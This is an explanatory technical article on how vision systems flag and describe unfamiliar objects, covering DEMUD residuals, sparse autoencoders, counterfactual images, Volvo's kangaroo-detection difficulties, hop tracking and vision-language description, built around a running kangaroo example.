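Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Jake Lee of Columbia University have studied features that have no name. Mars rovers send back more pictures each day than a planning team can study closely. A program can pick out the unusual ones, but the team then has to work out what is unusual about them.

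### Splitting a picture into the expected and the new

Wagstaff and Lee (2018), in *Interpretable Discovery in Large Image Data Sets*, built on DEMUD, an earlier algorithm that finds unusual entries in tables of measurements. Lee and Wagstaff (2019), in *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, improved the pictures and tested them on people. The method works as follows:

1. Run every picture through CaffeNet, a network trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, and record its features, 4,096 of them in one version.
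2. Model the pictures seen so far by their average features $\mu$ and the main directions in which their features vary, which form the columns of a matrix $U$.
3. Use this model to reconstruct the features $x$ of each remaining picture as closely as possible.
4. Subtract the reconstruction from the real features. What is left over is the *residual*.
5. Select the picture with the largest residual, add it to the pictures seen, and update the model.
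6. Turn the reconstruction and the residual back into pictures, using a second network that has learned to recover photographs from their features.

The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and the residual $r$ are

$$\hat{x} = UU^\top(x-\mu) + \mu, \qquad r = x - \hat{x}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a network has three features, the third of which has no name, and that the program has been shown only deer. The first feature, brown fur, varied with the light, while the other two hardly changed. The model therefore has a single direction, (1, 0, 0).

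| | Brown fur | Stance on four legs | Unnamed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| average deer, $\mu$ | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| kangaroo, $x$ | 1.5 | 0.2 | 3 |
| reconstruction, $\hat{x}$ | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| residual, $r$ | 0 | −1.8 | 3 |

The model can match the kangaroo's fur, because deer in poor light also had values around 1.5, but not its stance or the unnamed feature. The residual has a length of about 3.5, whereas a dark deer with features (1, 2, 0) would have a residual of 0. After the program adds the kangaroo to its model, a second kangaroo will leave only a small residual.

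The engineer has to limit the number of directions, because with three independent directions the model in this example could reconstruct any picture exactly, and no picture would ever count as new. Wagstaff and Lee kept 50 directions in their first experiments. A model of thousands of roadside training pictures would need a similar limit.

In a collection of yellow objects, the program selected a daisy. The picture made from the reconstruction looked like a pile of lemons, with the right colour but the wrong structure. The picture made from the residual showed the flower's dark centre and the fine lines of its petals, with hardly any yellow. When Wagstaff and Lee used raw pixel values instead of features, almost every pixel of the flower appeared as new, because small shifts in position or lighting change pixels everywhere.

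A residual is harder to turn into a picture than the features of a photograph. It contains negative values, such as the −1.8 for stance, which CaffeNet normally sets to zero before passing its features on. Lee and Wagstaff therefore trained the picture-making network on features taken before that step. Some residuals still produced blank or unreadable pictures because their values lay outside the range found in real photographs. For one layer, they shifted the values back into that range.

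### Finding new classes on Earth and Mars

To test the selections, Lee and Wagstaff counted how many different classes had turned up after each pick. The score compares this running count with that of a perfect search, which scores 100 by finding a new class at every pick until none are left. They took features from each of CaffeNet's last three layers, which run from fc6, the closest of the three to the image, to fc8, the closest to the class names.

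| Collection | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ImageNet classes of equal size | 86.4 | 87.9 | 94.1 | 83.1 |
| 20 ImageNet classes, ten with one picture each | 69.1 | 72.3 | 84.1 | 63.5 |
| 10 classes of yellow objects | 89.8 | 84.1 | 93.3 | 79.2 |
| 25 classes from the Curiosity rover | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.8 | 76.0 |

The ImageNet results overstate the method's performance because CaffeNet had trained on those classes. The Mars pictures are a fairer test. CaffeNet classified the rover's wheels as waffle irons, but DEMUD still used its features to find all 25 classes within 300 picks from 6,712 pictures. On nine kinds of stonefly larvae that even experts find hard to tell apart, DEMUD scored 95.4 with fc8 but only 67.6 with fc6.

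The fc8 layer was the best at finding new objects but the worst at showing what was new about them. With fc6, the program selected a school bus after a lemon and a daisy. The reconstruction matched the bus's yellow, and the residual showed windows, wheels and a stop sign. With fc8, the reconstructions were badly deformed and the residuals were blurred. Lee and Wagstaff used fc6 for the rest of their pictures, although it was less effective at finding new objects.

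The residual can also show a change in a familiar object. Early on, DEMUD selected a picture of an ultraviolet sensor on the rover, and it later selected a picture of the same sensor taken 772 Martian days after the first. The model reconstructed a clean sensor, and the residual showed the dust. But the residual doesn't separate the object from its surroundings. When DEMUD found a leopard cub among pictures labelled "tiger cub", the residual showed the leopard's spots and also a green leaf. If a roadside kangaroo stood beside an unusual sign, the residual might mostly show the sign.

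### What viewers made of the pictures

Lee and Wagstaff also ran an online survey, which 280 people completed. Everyone saw the same 20 pictures of yellow objects in order and judged whether each contained something new. One group saw only the photographs, while the other also saw the reconstruction and the residual, labelled "known content" and "new content".

The explanations did not make people more certain. The group that had them answered "not sure" 30 times out of 2,420, compared with 9 times out of 3,180 in the other group. They also didn't significantly increase the overall share of pictures that people called new. They made a difference for six pictures, about one of which could be due to chance. Three showed unusual members of a class that had already appeared, such as corn with a green can, and people with explanations were more likely to call these new. The other three showed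 classes that were actually new, and people with explanations were less likely to notice. Those three came early in the survey, so Lee and Wagstaff suspect that the participants hadn't yet learned to read the explanations.

This is weak support for using such pictures in a novelty report. The survey also didn't ask participants to describe what was new, which is the task that matters most for the kangaroo, and yellow fruit is easy to judge without help. *Integrating Novelty Detection Capabilities with MSL Mastcam Operations to Enhance Data Analysis* (2021), a later paper on Curiosity's main camera, had a similar problem. Its heat maps marked the novel parts of each picture well when they were easy to spot, but the rover's staff would probably have noticed those parts anyway.

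### Why a residual can't show a missing feature

If the network in the worked example had only the first two features, the kangaroo's residual would be (0, −1.8). A kangaroo with a thick tail and one with no tail would have the same residual. A better picture-making network couldn't restore the tail, because it receives only the features. It might draw an ordinary deer's tail, since it has learned what usually accompanies those features.

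The novelty flag has the same limit, as the Familiarity Hypothesis implies. Richer features help, but the simplest fix is to include the original photograph in the report, so that a person can see the tail even if the network did not detect it.

### Separating the difference into parts

Even when the features do capture the tail, a residual mixes every difference into one picture. The kangaroo's would combine its stance, its tail and perhaps the grass behind it. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate these. It translates a network's features $x$ into a larger set of units $z$, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the features from them:

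$$z = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + c\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k z_k$$

The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes every active unit. The loss is therefore lower when a recurring pattern, such as a striped surface, has its own unit. Training needs no labels, so a unit can stand for something that nobody has named. IPOW's unnamed concepts had the same purpose, but there were only 50.

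People work out what a unit responds to by looking at the pictures that activate it most. *ConceptScope* (2025) applies the autoencoder to small patches of each picture, so it can also outline the part that activates a unit. For the kangaroo, a report could mark the tail and show five other pictures, perhaps of rats and lizards, that activate the same unit.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) tested whether the units match properties that people recognise. On photographs of everyday scenes, their best autoencoder had a reasonably accurate unit for 58% of the labelled classes. Principal component analysis, which finds directions in much the same way as DEMUD, had one for only 8%. On fish, the autoencoder had such a unit for seven of ten body parts, although it was given no labels for them. Parts that took up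 less of the pictures were harder to find, so a tail that rarely appears in the training data would probably be hard to find too.

An autoencoder can have more than 16,000 units, so a person needs to know which ones to look at. Beattie and colleagues rank them by how well each one separates two groups of pictures:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\bigl|\text{AUROC} - 0.5\bigr|$$

A unit that separates kangaroos from deer with an AUROC of 0.95 has a selectivity of 0.9. Calculating selectivity requires several pictures of the new animal, so it can't explain the first sighting.

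Beattie and colleagues tried this on *Heliconius* butterflies, in which different species have evolved to look almost identical. They compared three pairs of lookalikes, using only the species labels. For each pair, an expert examined the five highest-ranked units and found that three to five of them matched a trait biologists already use, such as the fringe of the hindwing. The researchers don't claim to have discovered any new traits. The test shows that the ranking can bring up real differences, but only one expert judged the units, and that expert is also an author of the work.

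A unit that seems to represent a property may instead respond to something that often occurs with it. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) checked for this with edited photographs. They matched units to attributes that people had marked in bird pictures, allowing up to three units per attribute because an autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one unit for stripes and another for the belly. They then used an image generator to change only one attribute of a bird, for instance from a plain breast to a spotted one. If the units track these attributes, those for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off.

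Trained autoencoders did far better on this test than untrained ones. Among autoencoders of one common type, the larger ones matched the attributes better on ordinary photographs but responded worse to the edits, which suggests that some of their matches were coincidences. Classifiers trained directly on the attribute labels matched the attributes much better than any of the autoencoders did, so the network's features contain information that the autoencoders don't isolate in a few units. The features could therefore represent a tail even if no autoencoder unit corresponded to it.

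### How well the names fit

Showing a unit's pictures takes space and the reader's time, so researchers have tried to name the units automatically. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) finds the units first, then uses CLIP to match each one to a word from a large vocabulary. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) names units the same way, then checks whether the names are valid. One of its models had 140 valid concepts, including "smile" and "trio" (for groups of three).

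A name can fail because the pictures that activate a unit have nothing in common, or because they share something that the name doesn't describe. In *Discover-then-Name*'s user study, participants answered a separate question about each, but both questions covered only the pictures that activate the unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, point out that a name can fit those pictures and still be wrong about the rest. For example, if most pictures of dogs don't activate a unit named "dog", its top pictures won't reveal that.

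Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measured how well a unit's activity correlated with the presence of the named thing across a whole collection of photographs. A perfect name would score 1 and an irrelevant one about 0. Paid online workers judged names from five methods for 100 ordinary units in each of two image networks. The best method, which chooses names from a fixed list of concepts, averaged 0.19, and the others averaged between 0.12 and 0.16. Two of the others use large language models to write free descriptions, which Oikarinen and colleagues think are often too specific because they are based only on the photographs that activate a unit most strongly. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time in a trial, and their errors probably lowered all the scores.

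The units of a sparse autoencoder should be easier to name, since each is meant to stand for one thing. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested this with a chain of models:

1. Divide each picture into 16 tiles and have a captioning model describe each tile.
2. Give a language model the captions from five pictures that strongly activate a unit, along with the unit's activity in each tile, and ask what the active tiles have in common.
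3. Give a language model that answer and the captions from ten other pictures, and ask it to predict the unit's activity in each tile.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

They tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and picture collection. The best averaged 0.43 and the worst 0.02. In a small survey, people went through the same steps for two units. They averaged 0.51 for a unit that responded to branches and 0.63 for one that responded to water, while the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. So people also found these two units hard to predict, even though most had correctly identified the branches and the water.

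A low score may come from captions that left out the relevant detail, or from a unit that responds to several unrelated things, rather than from a bad name. Chiaburu and colleagues also found that the names were mostly generic, which they partly blame on the captions. If a caption for the kangaroo mentioned only "brown fur", the thickness of the tail would be lost before the naming began. Language itself may also be part of the difficulty. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), written explanations scored 0.16 for units that respond to images and 0.24 for units that respond to text.

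None of these studies gives a percentage of correct names, and their scores aren't directly comparable because the studies used different pictures and kinds of unit. But all the scores are low enough that a report shouldn't present an automatic name as a fact. If the unit for the tail were named "branch", a driver might think the animal was carrying one. It would be safer to show the marked tail with the unit's other pictures and let the person choose the word.

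### Changing the picture until it looks familiar

A *counterfactual image* shows what would have to change for the detector to classify the object as familiar. The simplest method searches for the smallest change to the original picture that moves it across the detector's threshold. The viewer compares the changed picture with the original and sees the difference without needing a word for it.

The four-feature classifier used earlier to explain the flag gave the kangaroo a deer logit of 6.15, below its threshold of 8. Raising either the stance feature from 0.2 to 1.13 or the hooves feature from 0.5 to 1.73 would bring the logit up to the threshold. One counterfactual might therefore show the kangaroo on all fours, and another might show it with hooves. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) generate several versions of each unusual picture because an object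 can be unusual in more than one way.

*AR-Pro* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to "repair" an unusual object and show what it should have looked like. The paper tests this on industrial inspection images, where it makes sense because a scratched part has an obvious undamaged version. A kangaroo isn't a damaged deer, so repairing it would show only what the detector has learned about deer.

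A counterfactual image also depends on the detector's score more directly than a residual does. It has to change only the features that affect the score, while a residual includes every feature that the model of familiar pictures fails to match, even one that has no effect on the deer logit. The kangaroo on all fours and the kangaroo with hooves would both keep the thick tail, so a viewer could easily conclude that the tail was familiar.

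## Describing motion, which a single picture does not show

The methods described so far can't produce the fourth line of the report on the kangaroo, "It moves by hopping", because they all describe an object from one picture. That line may be the most important one for a driver, who has to guess where the animal will be in a second or two. Kangaroos' movement also caused trouble for Volvo's engineers when they tried to make cars detect the animals.

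### Volvo's trials near Canberra

In 2015 a team from Volvo Cars filmed kangaroos at the Tidbinbilla Nature Reserve near Canberra, to gather data for a system that would detect them and brake before a collision. In Sweden, the company had already studied moose, reindeer and cows, which are larger and slower. Its equipment used a radar in the grille to scan for moving objects and a windscreen camera to help work out which way they were heading. Volvo put the system's reaction time at 0.05 seconds and a driver's at about 1.2 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.4 metres in the first interval and 33 metres in the second.

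Two years later David Pickett, the technical manager of Volvo Australia, told the broadcaster ABC that the work was proving difficult. According to the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*, the 2017 S90 and XC90 models monitored the road for deer, elk and caribou, but the way kangaroos move confused the system. One problem was judging distance, because a kangaroo in mid-air, Pickett said, "actually looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer".

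The other problem was recognising the animal at all. Matthews (2017) quotes Pickett as saying a kangaroo has a different shape when it sits, stands and moves. In CGTN's *Kangaroos pose a unique problem to driverless cars in Australia*, Pickett compares this with detecting people, who vary in height and clothing, so the system identifies them by how they walk.

In the *Detecting obstructions with City Safety* section of the 2017 S90 manual, Volvo tells drivers that detection works best when the camera has a side view of a large animal, such as a moose or a horse, with a clear outline and a normal pattern of movement. A hopping kangaroo is smaller than a moose, keeps changing its outline and moves very differently from a horse. Its unusual movement therefore made it easier for the system to miss, although it would help a person identify the animal.

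The S90's system assists a human driver, whom Volvo holds responsible for driving safely, although many headlines were about driverless cars. According to the World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017), Volvo told ABC that after 18 months of study it still had no reliable way to detect kangaroos on the road. Pickett added that this would not delay the introduction of driverless cars in Australia.

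Kangaroos were new to Volvo's animal detector, but the people who built it already knew about them. The company had filmed kangaroos in 2015, although the University of York's *Staying safe in an uncertain world* (2020) suggests that Volvo's designers may not have anticipated them when they began Australian tests in 2017. In CarAdvice's *Volvo Animal Detection*, which appeared before the feature went on sale, a Volvo engineer acknowledges that the first version would concentrate on larger animals such as moose and cows.

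Other groups have since treated the kangaroo as a known class. Saleh, Hossny and Nahavandi (2018) had few labelled pictures of kangaroos in traffic, so for *Effective Vehicle-Based Kangaroo Detection for Collision Warning Systems Using Region-Based Convolutional Networks* they generated 17,000 artificial depth images, in which each pixel records a distance. A detector trained on some of these reached an average precision of 92%. *Animal Warning System That May Save Lives Begins Trial on Australian Highway* (Vázquez, 2026) describes a trial that began in 2026 on a 300-metre stretch of the Monaro Highway south of Canberra. The system uses heat-sensing and ordinary cameras to detect kangaroos, deer, wombats and other wildlife. When it detects an animal, it lights up a roadside sign, which doesn't require predicting the animal's path.

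In August 2026, Volvo Cars announced its own Large Animal Alert, which lets a car that detects a large animal warn other drivers. The announcement doesn't mention kangaroos and lists only Europe, the United States and Canada as places where the feature will be available.

### How a hop looks like a retreat

According to ITS International's *Kangaroos confusing autonomous vehicles*, the cars used the ground as a reference point to judge an animal's distance. A simplified model, not Volvo's own algorithm, illustrates the error this can cause. It assumes a flat road, a camera at height $h$, and a program that treats the lowest point of every object as touching the road.

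The program measures how steeply the line of sight to the animal's feet slopes down from the horizontal. If the feet are on the road at a distance $\hat d$, the slope is $h/\hat d$. If they are really at a height $z$ above the road and a distance $d$ away, the slope is only $(h-z)/d$. The program sees the second slope but interprets it as the first:

$$\frac{h}{\hat d} = \frac{h-z}{d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat d = \frac{d\,h}{h-z}$$

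For a camera 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo 30 metres away, the estimates would be:

| Height of the feet | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 30 m |
| 0.2 m | 35 m |
| 0.4 m | 42 m |
| 0.6 m | 52.5 m |
| 0.8 m | 70 m |

When the feet are 0.6 metres up, the estimated distance is 75% too long, whatever the true distance. At 1.4 metres, the feet are level with the camera and the estimate is infinite. A true distance of 30 metres would be estimated as 52.5 metres in the first case. A car travelling at 100 km/h covers 30 metres in 1.1 seconds and 52.5 metres in 1.9 seconds, so the program would overestimate the time left to brake by 0.8 seconds.

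The error in speed is even worse. *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*, a 2025 review, describes a system that estimates distance from the camera's geometry and calculates relative speed from the last five estimates. Suppose such a system runs at 30 frames per second and the kangaroo jumps 0.6 metres straight up. Over the first five frames, its feet rise by about 0.37 metres and the estimated distance grows from 30 to 41 metres. If the camera is stationary, the system would calculate that the kangaroo is moving away at about 290 km/h, and then approaching just as fast on the way down.

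A higher camera reduces the error. From a post 5 metres tall, the same kangaroo at the top of its hop would seem to be 34 metres away. Radar avoids the error because it measures distance from the time an echo takes to return. Volvo's system had radar, so the ground-plane model probably explains only part of its trouble.

The program can also check for this error by comparing the animal's size between pictures. If the kangaroo had really moved from 30 to 52.5 metres away, its image would have shrunk to 57% of its former height. An animal whose feet rise in the picture while its size hardly changes is more likely to be hopping than retreating. The program can make this comparison without knowing what the animal is. To judge distance from size in a single picture, it would need to know the animal's real height, which it can't look up for a new object. The check isn't perfect, because the height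 of a kangaroo's image also changes as the animal stretches and folds its body to hop.

### Why the classifier has no word for hopping

A still-image classifier computes its features from one picture, so they cannot capture changes from one picture to the next. If an engineer ran the roadside classifier on every frame of a video of a hopping kangaroo and averaged the results, shuffling the frames would not change the answer.

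A classifier also doesn't need to represent motion to do well in training. For example, the correct label for a deer is "deer" whether it is standing, walking or running. The classifier may still have features for postures, such as legs tucked under the body, and someone could name one of them "leaping". But a posture is only indirect evidence of motion. A photograph of an animal with its feet off the ground could show one hop, the start of a fall or a dog jumping for a ball. A single photograph also can't show regular hopping, which involves several jumps.

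### From a path to a sentence

To describe an object as hopping, a program needs to follow it through a video, measure its path and have a rule that connects the measurements to a word. Collision-warning systems already follow objects through video. *Comprehensive Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Tools for Driver Monitoring*, a 2024 review, describes one that detects vehicles in each frame, gives each an identity, and follows it with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the vehicle will be in the next frame, then corrects the prediction when the frame arrives.

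The same approach could produce a sentence about the kangaroo:

1. **Find the animal in every frame.** The detector needs to draw a box around it even though it belongs to no known class.
2. **Link the boxes.** The tracker decides which box in the new frame continues which path.
3. **Remove the camera's own movement.** A camera in a moving car pitches and shakes, so the program measures the feet relative to the horizon or the road.
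4. **Find the landings.** These are the moments when the feet stop falling and touch the road.
5. **Measure the path between landings.** This gives the length, height and period of each hop.
6. **Choose a word and fill in a template.**

The third step matters because a hop is small in the picture. If a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a kangaroo 30 metres away that hops 0.6 metres high would move up by about 20 pixels. If the car's nose dips by one degree, everything in the picture moves up by about 17 pixels, so a bump in the road could look almost like a hop.

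The landings also correct the distance error, because the ground-plane estimate is right when the feet are on the ground. The program can estimate the distance at two successive landings and assume that the animal moved steadily between them. If $y_0$ is how far below the horizon the feet would appear at that distance on the ground, and $y$ is how far below it they actually appear, their height is

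$$z = h\left(1-\frac{y}{y_0}\right)$$

For the kangaroo, this gives 1.4 × (1 − 27/47), or about 0.6 metres.

Suppose a roadside camera records 30 frames per second and the kangaroo lands at frames 0, 24, 48 and 72. Its period is 24 frames, or 0.8 seconds. If its feet touch the road for 3 of those frames, it spends the other 21, or 0.7 seconds, in the air. The time in the air provides a second estimate of the height. An object that goes up and comes down under gravity alone spends half of its time $T$ falling, so it rises by

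$$H = \frac{gT^2}{8} = \frac{9.81 \times 0.7^2}{8} \approx 0.6 \text{ metres}$$

This agrees with the estimate from the picture. Strictly, the formula applies to the animal's centre of mass, and its feet can rise higher if it tucks in its legs. But a large difference between the two estimates could be a sign of a tracking error.

Cook reported hops of seven or eight feet. If the landings are 2.4 metres apart, at the upper end of that range, the animal is moving at 3 metres per second. The program could now fill in its template: "It is crossing the road from left to right in hops about 2.4 metres long, one every 0.8 seconds." A driver needs only "hopping, left to right", but the measurements may help someone identify the animal later.

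The program chooses the word "hops" using a rule that someone has written in advance. The rule might require that the whole animal leaves the ground at regular intervals and that both hind feet land together. Without the second condition, it would also fit a bounding deer. Checking this requires tracking individual feet, which is harder than tracking a box around the animal. If grass hides the feet, the program should report only "moves in leaps".

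Period, height and contact with the ground are attributes in the same sense as fur and hooves, but a program can measure them without having learned them from known classes. It can therefore describe hopping even if none of the six roadside classes hops. The program still has to find the animal, which BOUND usually failed to do with new objects. A few missing frames do little harm because the tracker can predict the path across them, but if the detector misses the animal in every frame, there is no path to measure.

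The tracker can also erase the movement it should measure. A Kalman filter designed for objects that move smoothly, as cars do, may treat the kangaroo's rise and fall as measurement noise and average it away. The program should therefore keep the original positions as well as the smoothed ones. Sampling too few frames has a similar effect. If the program sampled one frame every 0.8 seconds, each frame would show the kangaroo at the same point in its hop, and the animal would appear to glide.

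Measuring a rhythm also takes time. The program needs at least three landings to find two equal intervals, which takes 1.6 seconds for this kangaroo. A car at 100 km/h travels 44 metres in that time, so the program shouldn't wait until it has identified hopping to give a warning. It could first report "unknown animal, moving left to right", which takes only a few frames, and add "hops" once it has measured the rhythm.

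Even a simple measurement such as speed can help a person notice a classification error. Zheng (2026), in *100 days behind the wheel of a self-driving car*, reports on daily tests of Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in Queensland, where he and his colleagues recorded more than 500 safety-critical events. The system repeatedly mistook e-scooter riders for pedestrians, who behave very differently. A rider at 20 km/h moves four times as fast as a pedestrian at 5 km/h, so a person who was told the speed could notice that the "pedestrian" was moving much too fast to be walking. Zheng doesn't say what caused the error, so it may not have been a lack of information about speed.

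### Recognising new activities in video

A program can also learn to recognise types of movement from labelled videos, instead of measuring a path. Most of this research is about people. In *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when such a program is shown activities it hasn't learned.

The researchers combined three versions of Kinetics, a collection of labelled videos of human activities that grew from about 400 classes to about 700. Their programs first learned the activities in the oldest version. The researchers then added the rest in ten stages, each with between 14 and 46 new classes mixed in with known ones, for a total of 718. At every stage, a program first had to classify the videos without help. It could then request labels, and the researchers provided all, half or none of them.

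The test separates novelty detection, which flags whether a video is new, from *novelty recognition*, which sorts the unknown videos into groups that correspond to real activities. For example, a program might put videos of people ironing their hair into "unknown class 1" and videos of people blow-drying it into "unknown class 2" until someone names the classes. If the method worked for animals, it could group all the videos of hopping under "unknown movement 1", and a person would have to name the movement only once.

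Prijatelj and colleagues used two video networks, X3D and TimeSformer, both trained on the oldest version of Kinetics and then left unchanged. The simpler programs added a new classifier on top and flagged a video when its highest softmax probability was too low. Another program modelled the features of each class as a set of clusters, flagged videos that fitted no cluster well, and grouped the flagged videos.

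Performance fell as new activities arrived, even for programs that received every label. The researchers take this to mean that features learned from the first 400 activities don't carry over well to later ones. The programs also did poorly at grouping activities. The researchers used a score that is 1 when the groups match the real activities perfectly and 0 when they give no information about them. Most scores were below 0.1, and the best program never exceeded 0.4.

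The clustering program that received no labels after the first stage was the best at grouping. It was also the fastest to react when a new activity appeared, though the researchers suspect this was partly because it tended to call everything unknown. The version that received all the labels called nearly everything known. Its accuracy at detecting novelty still looked respectable because known activities were more common. Of the first stage's test videos, 1,128 showed known activities and 179 showed new ones, so a program that always answered "known" would be right 86% of the time.

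A label such as "swimming" also doesn't prove that the network recognised a movement, since it may have recognised the pool. Prijatelj and colleagues found their programs did slightly worse on videos in which people filled more of the picture. They suggest the surroundings may help the programs classify videos, but warn that the programs may depend on them too much. A network trained on Australian wildlife videos could learn to associate hopping with dry grass at dusk.

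Changes unrelated to the activity also caused errors. When the researchers altered videos of known activities in six ways, both networks became less accurate, especially when the picture was rotated or its colours were inverted. A tilted roadside camera could therefore make a familiar movement look new.

These networks date from 2022 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what the best current ones could achieve. But even a network that scored better on this test would not produce the fourth line of the kangaroo's report, because it would group videos without describing what they have in common. The earlier programs that Prijatelj and colleagues mention include OSVidCap, which writes captions for videos and which its developers tested with unknown activities, and Activity Explorer, which can pick out possible new activities but leaves the user to update the list of classes.

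### Checking that the sentence came from the motion

A captioning model could produce "it hops" without using the motion. If it recognises a kangaroo, it may just repeat what people usually write about kangaroos. The sentence would often be true, but the model might fail on an animal it can't name, which is when a description of its movement is most useful.

One way to test this is to show the model a video of a kangaroo that isn't hopping. When kangaroos graze, they move slowly with their front paws on the ground and lean on their tails. If the model still writes "hops", it is describing the species and not the video. Another test is to show a three-second video that repeats a single photograph of a kangaroo in mid-air. The model should answer that nothing moves.

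Sentences with measurements are easier to check. To check "one hop every 0.8 seconds", a person can count and time the landings in a recording. This doesn't require knowing the animal's name, so it also works for an animal that neither the program nor the viewer has seen before.

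## Having a vision-language model write the description

A template, such as the one for the hopping kangaroo, can use only the words someone has put into it. A *vision-language model*, which learns from images and text together, has a much larger vocabulary. Some of these models measure how well a picture matches a phrase, and others write text about the picture. The roadside classifier would still flag the object as new, and the vision-language model would describe it.

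### Matching a picture to phrases

CLIP, which IPOW uses to turn attributes into numbers, is the best-known model of the matching kind. One of its two networks turns a picture into a list of numbers $v$, and the other turns a phrase into a list $t$ of the same length. Training on captioned pictures adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption give lists that point in similar directions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

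$$\text{similarity} = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

A program can describe the kangaroo by comparing its picture with many phrases and keeping those that match. These similarities are illustrative:

| Phrase | Similarity |
|---|---|
| an animal with a long tail | 0.31 |
| a deer | 0.29 |
| an animal with hooves | 0.22 |
| a vehicle | 0.14 |

The similarities aren't probabilities, and each model has its own scale, so an engineer has to work out what counts as a match. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for 37 models in *What Remains OOD?*. They took 2,000 ordinary pictures, including pets and handwritten digits, and found each picture's highest similarity to any of 553 test phrases. They set each model's threshold so that about 95% of these pictures scored no higher. The threshold was 0.295 for one of the original CLIP models, so only "long tail" would count as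 a match in the table. For versions of the newer SigLIP 2, it was about 0.13.

Luo and colleagues then tested whether pictures of less common things scored above the threshold for the right phrase. The phrases covered subjects such as fictional things, culturally specific objects, fine textures and concepts that change over time. The best model recognised 79.8% of the 30,752 pictures and 59.6% of a harder subset. Newer models did only slightly better on the harder subset, averaging 52.4% for those from 2025 compared with 48.4% for those from 2022.

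The figures probably understate how well a program that only ranks phrases would do, because a picture can fall below the threshold even when the right phrase matches it better than any other. But on the harder subset, the 37 models recognised an average of 68.9% of fictional things and only 24.6% of fine-grained details and textures. So a program that relies on matching may identify the kangaroo as a furry animal and still miss the details that set it apart.

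### Searching a scene for phrases

An *open-vocabulary detector* compares phrases with regions of a picture instead of the whole picture. The user supplies a list of phrases, and the detector draws a box around each region that matches one. It may find kangaroos without retraining, but only if someone thinks to put "kangaroo" on the list.

Li and Xiang write that otherwise a detector tends to label an object as the listed class it resembles, and to draw no box if it resembles none of them. Given the six roadside classes, the detector would probably label the kangaroo a deer and miss a suitcase.

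Adding the word "object" to the list helps little. Li and Xiang tried this with YOLO-World, a widely used open-vocabulary detector. Its unknown recall was 16.6% at the first stage of the OWOD split and only 2.1% on nuScenes, a collection of real driving scenes. The known classes at the first stage of the nuScenes test were vehicles, so the "unknown" objects included pedestrians. YOLO-World's training pictures almost certainly included people, but it rarely marked them without a suitable phrase on the list.

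Li and Xiang's remedy has two parts. The first replaces "object" with an artificial phrase that exists only as a list of numbers. If $w_0$ is the list for "object" and $\bar w$ is the average of the lists for the known classes, the new one is

$$w_U = w_0 - \alpha\,\frac{\bar w}{\lVert \bar w\rVert}$$

A region now scores highly if it resembles an object in general but not the known classes. If α is 0.5, a suitcase with a similarity of 0.27 to "object" and 0.12 to the known average scores 0.27 − 0.06 = 0.21. A deer with similarities of 0.30 and 0.28 scores 0.16. A kangaroo with 0.29 and 0.26 also scores 0.16, so this part helps with the suitcase but not the kangaroo.

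The second part deals with lookalikes. For every known class, a small network learns to place examples of that class close together. When a region matches "deer" but lies far from the other deer, the detector changes its label to "unknown". Both parts also use labelled pictures to fine-tune the numbers for the known class names. On nuScenes, the first-stage results were:

| Version | Unknown recall | New objects given a known name |
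|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World with "object" | 2.1% | 12,316 |
| artificial phrase | 24.5% | 18,241 |
| check for lookalikes | 28.8% | 1,653 |
| both | 45.5% | 1,724 |

With the artificial phrase alone, the detector finds more new objects but also misnames more of them, apparently because fine-tuning the class names leads to more detections of every kind. The check for lookalikes removes most of those errors. With both parts, unknown recall on the OWOD split rose to 73.5%, though this measure doesn't count false alarms. The detector still outputs only the word "unknown" for a new object. To describe the object, a program would have to match its box against descriptive phrases afterwards.

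### Writing instead of matching

A captioning model doesn't need a list of phrases, because it writes its own text one word at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, given the picture $I$ and the words so far. The probability of a whole caption $S$ with words $S_1, S_2, \dots$ is the product of these, or in logarithms

$$\log P(S \mid I) = \sum_z \log P(S_z \mid I, S_1, \dots, S_{z-1})$$

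A vision-language model can produce a fluent sentence about anything, because some word is always the most probable next one. In *A Baseline for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples in Image Captioning*, Shalev, Shalev and Keshet (2022) gave captioning models pictures of objects that were absent from their training images. The captions sounded natural but were only loosely related to the pictures.

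The probabilities can still help a program decide whether to trust a caption. Suppose a model writes "a deer standing in a field" for both a deer and the kangaroo. For the deer, it gives "deer", "standing" and "field" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.50. For the kangaroo, it gives the same words 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, which multiply to 0.14. If the other words have probabilities near 1, a program with a threshold of 0.3 would keep the first caption and withhold the second.

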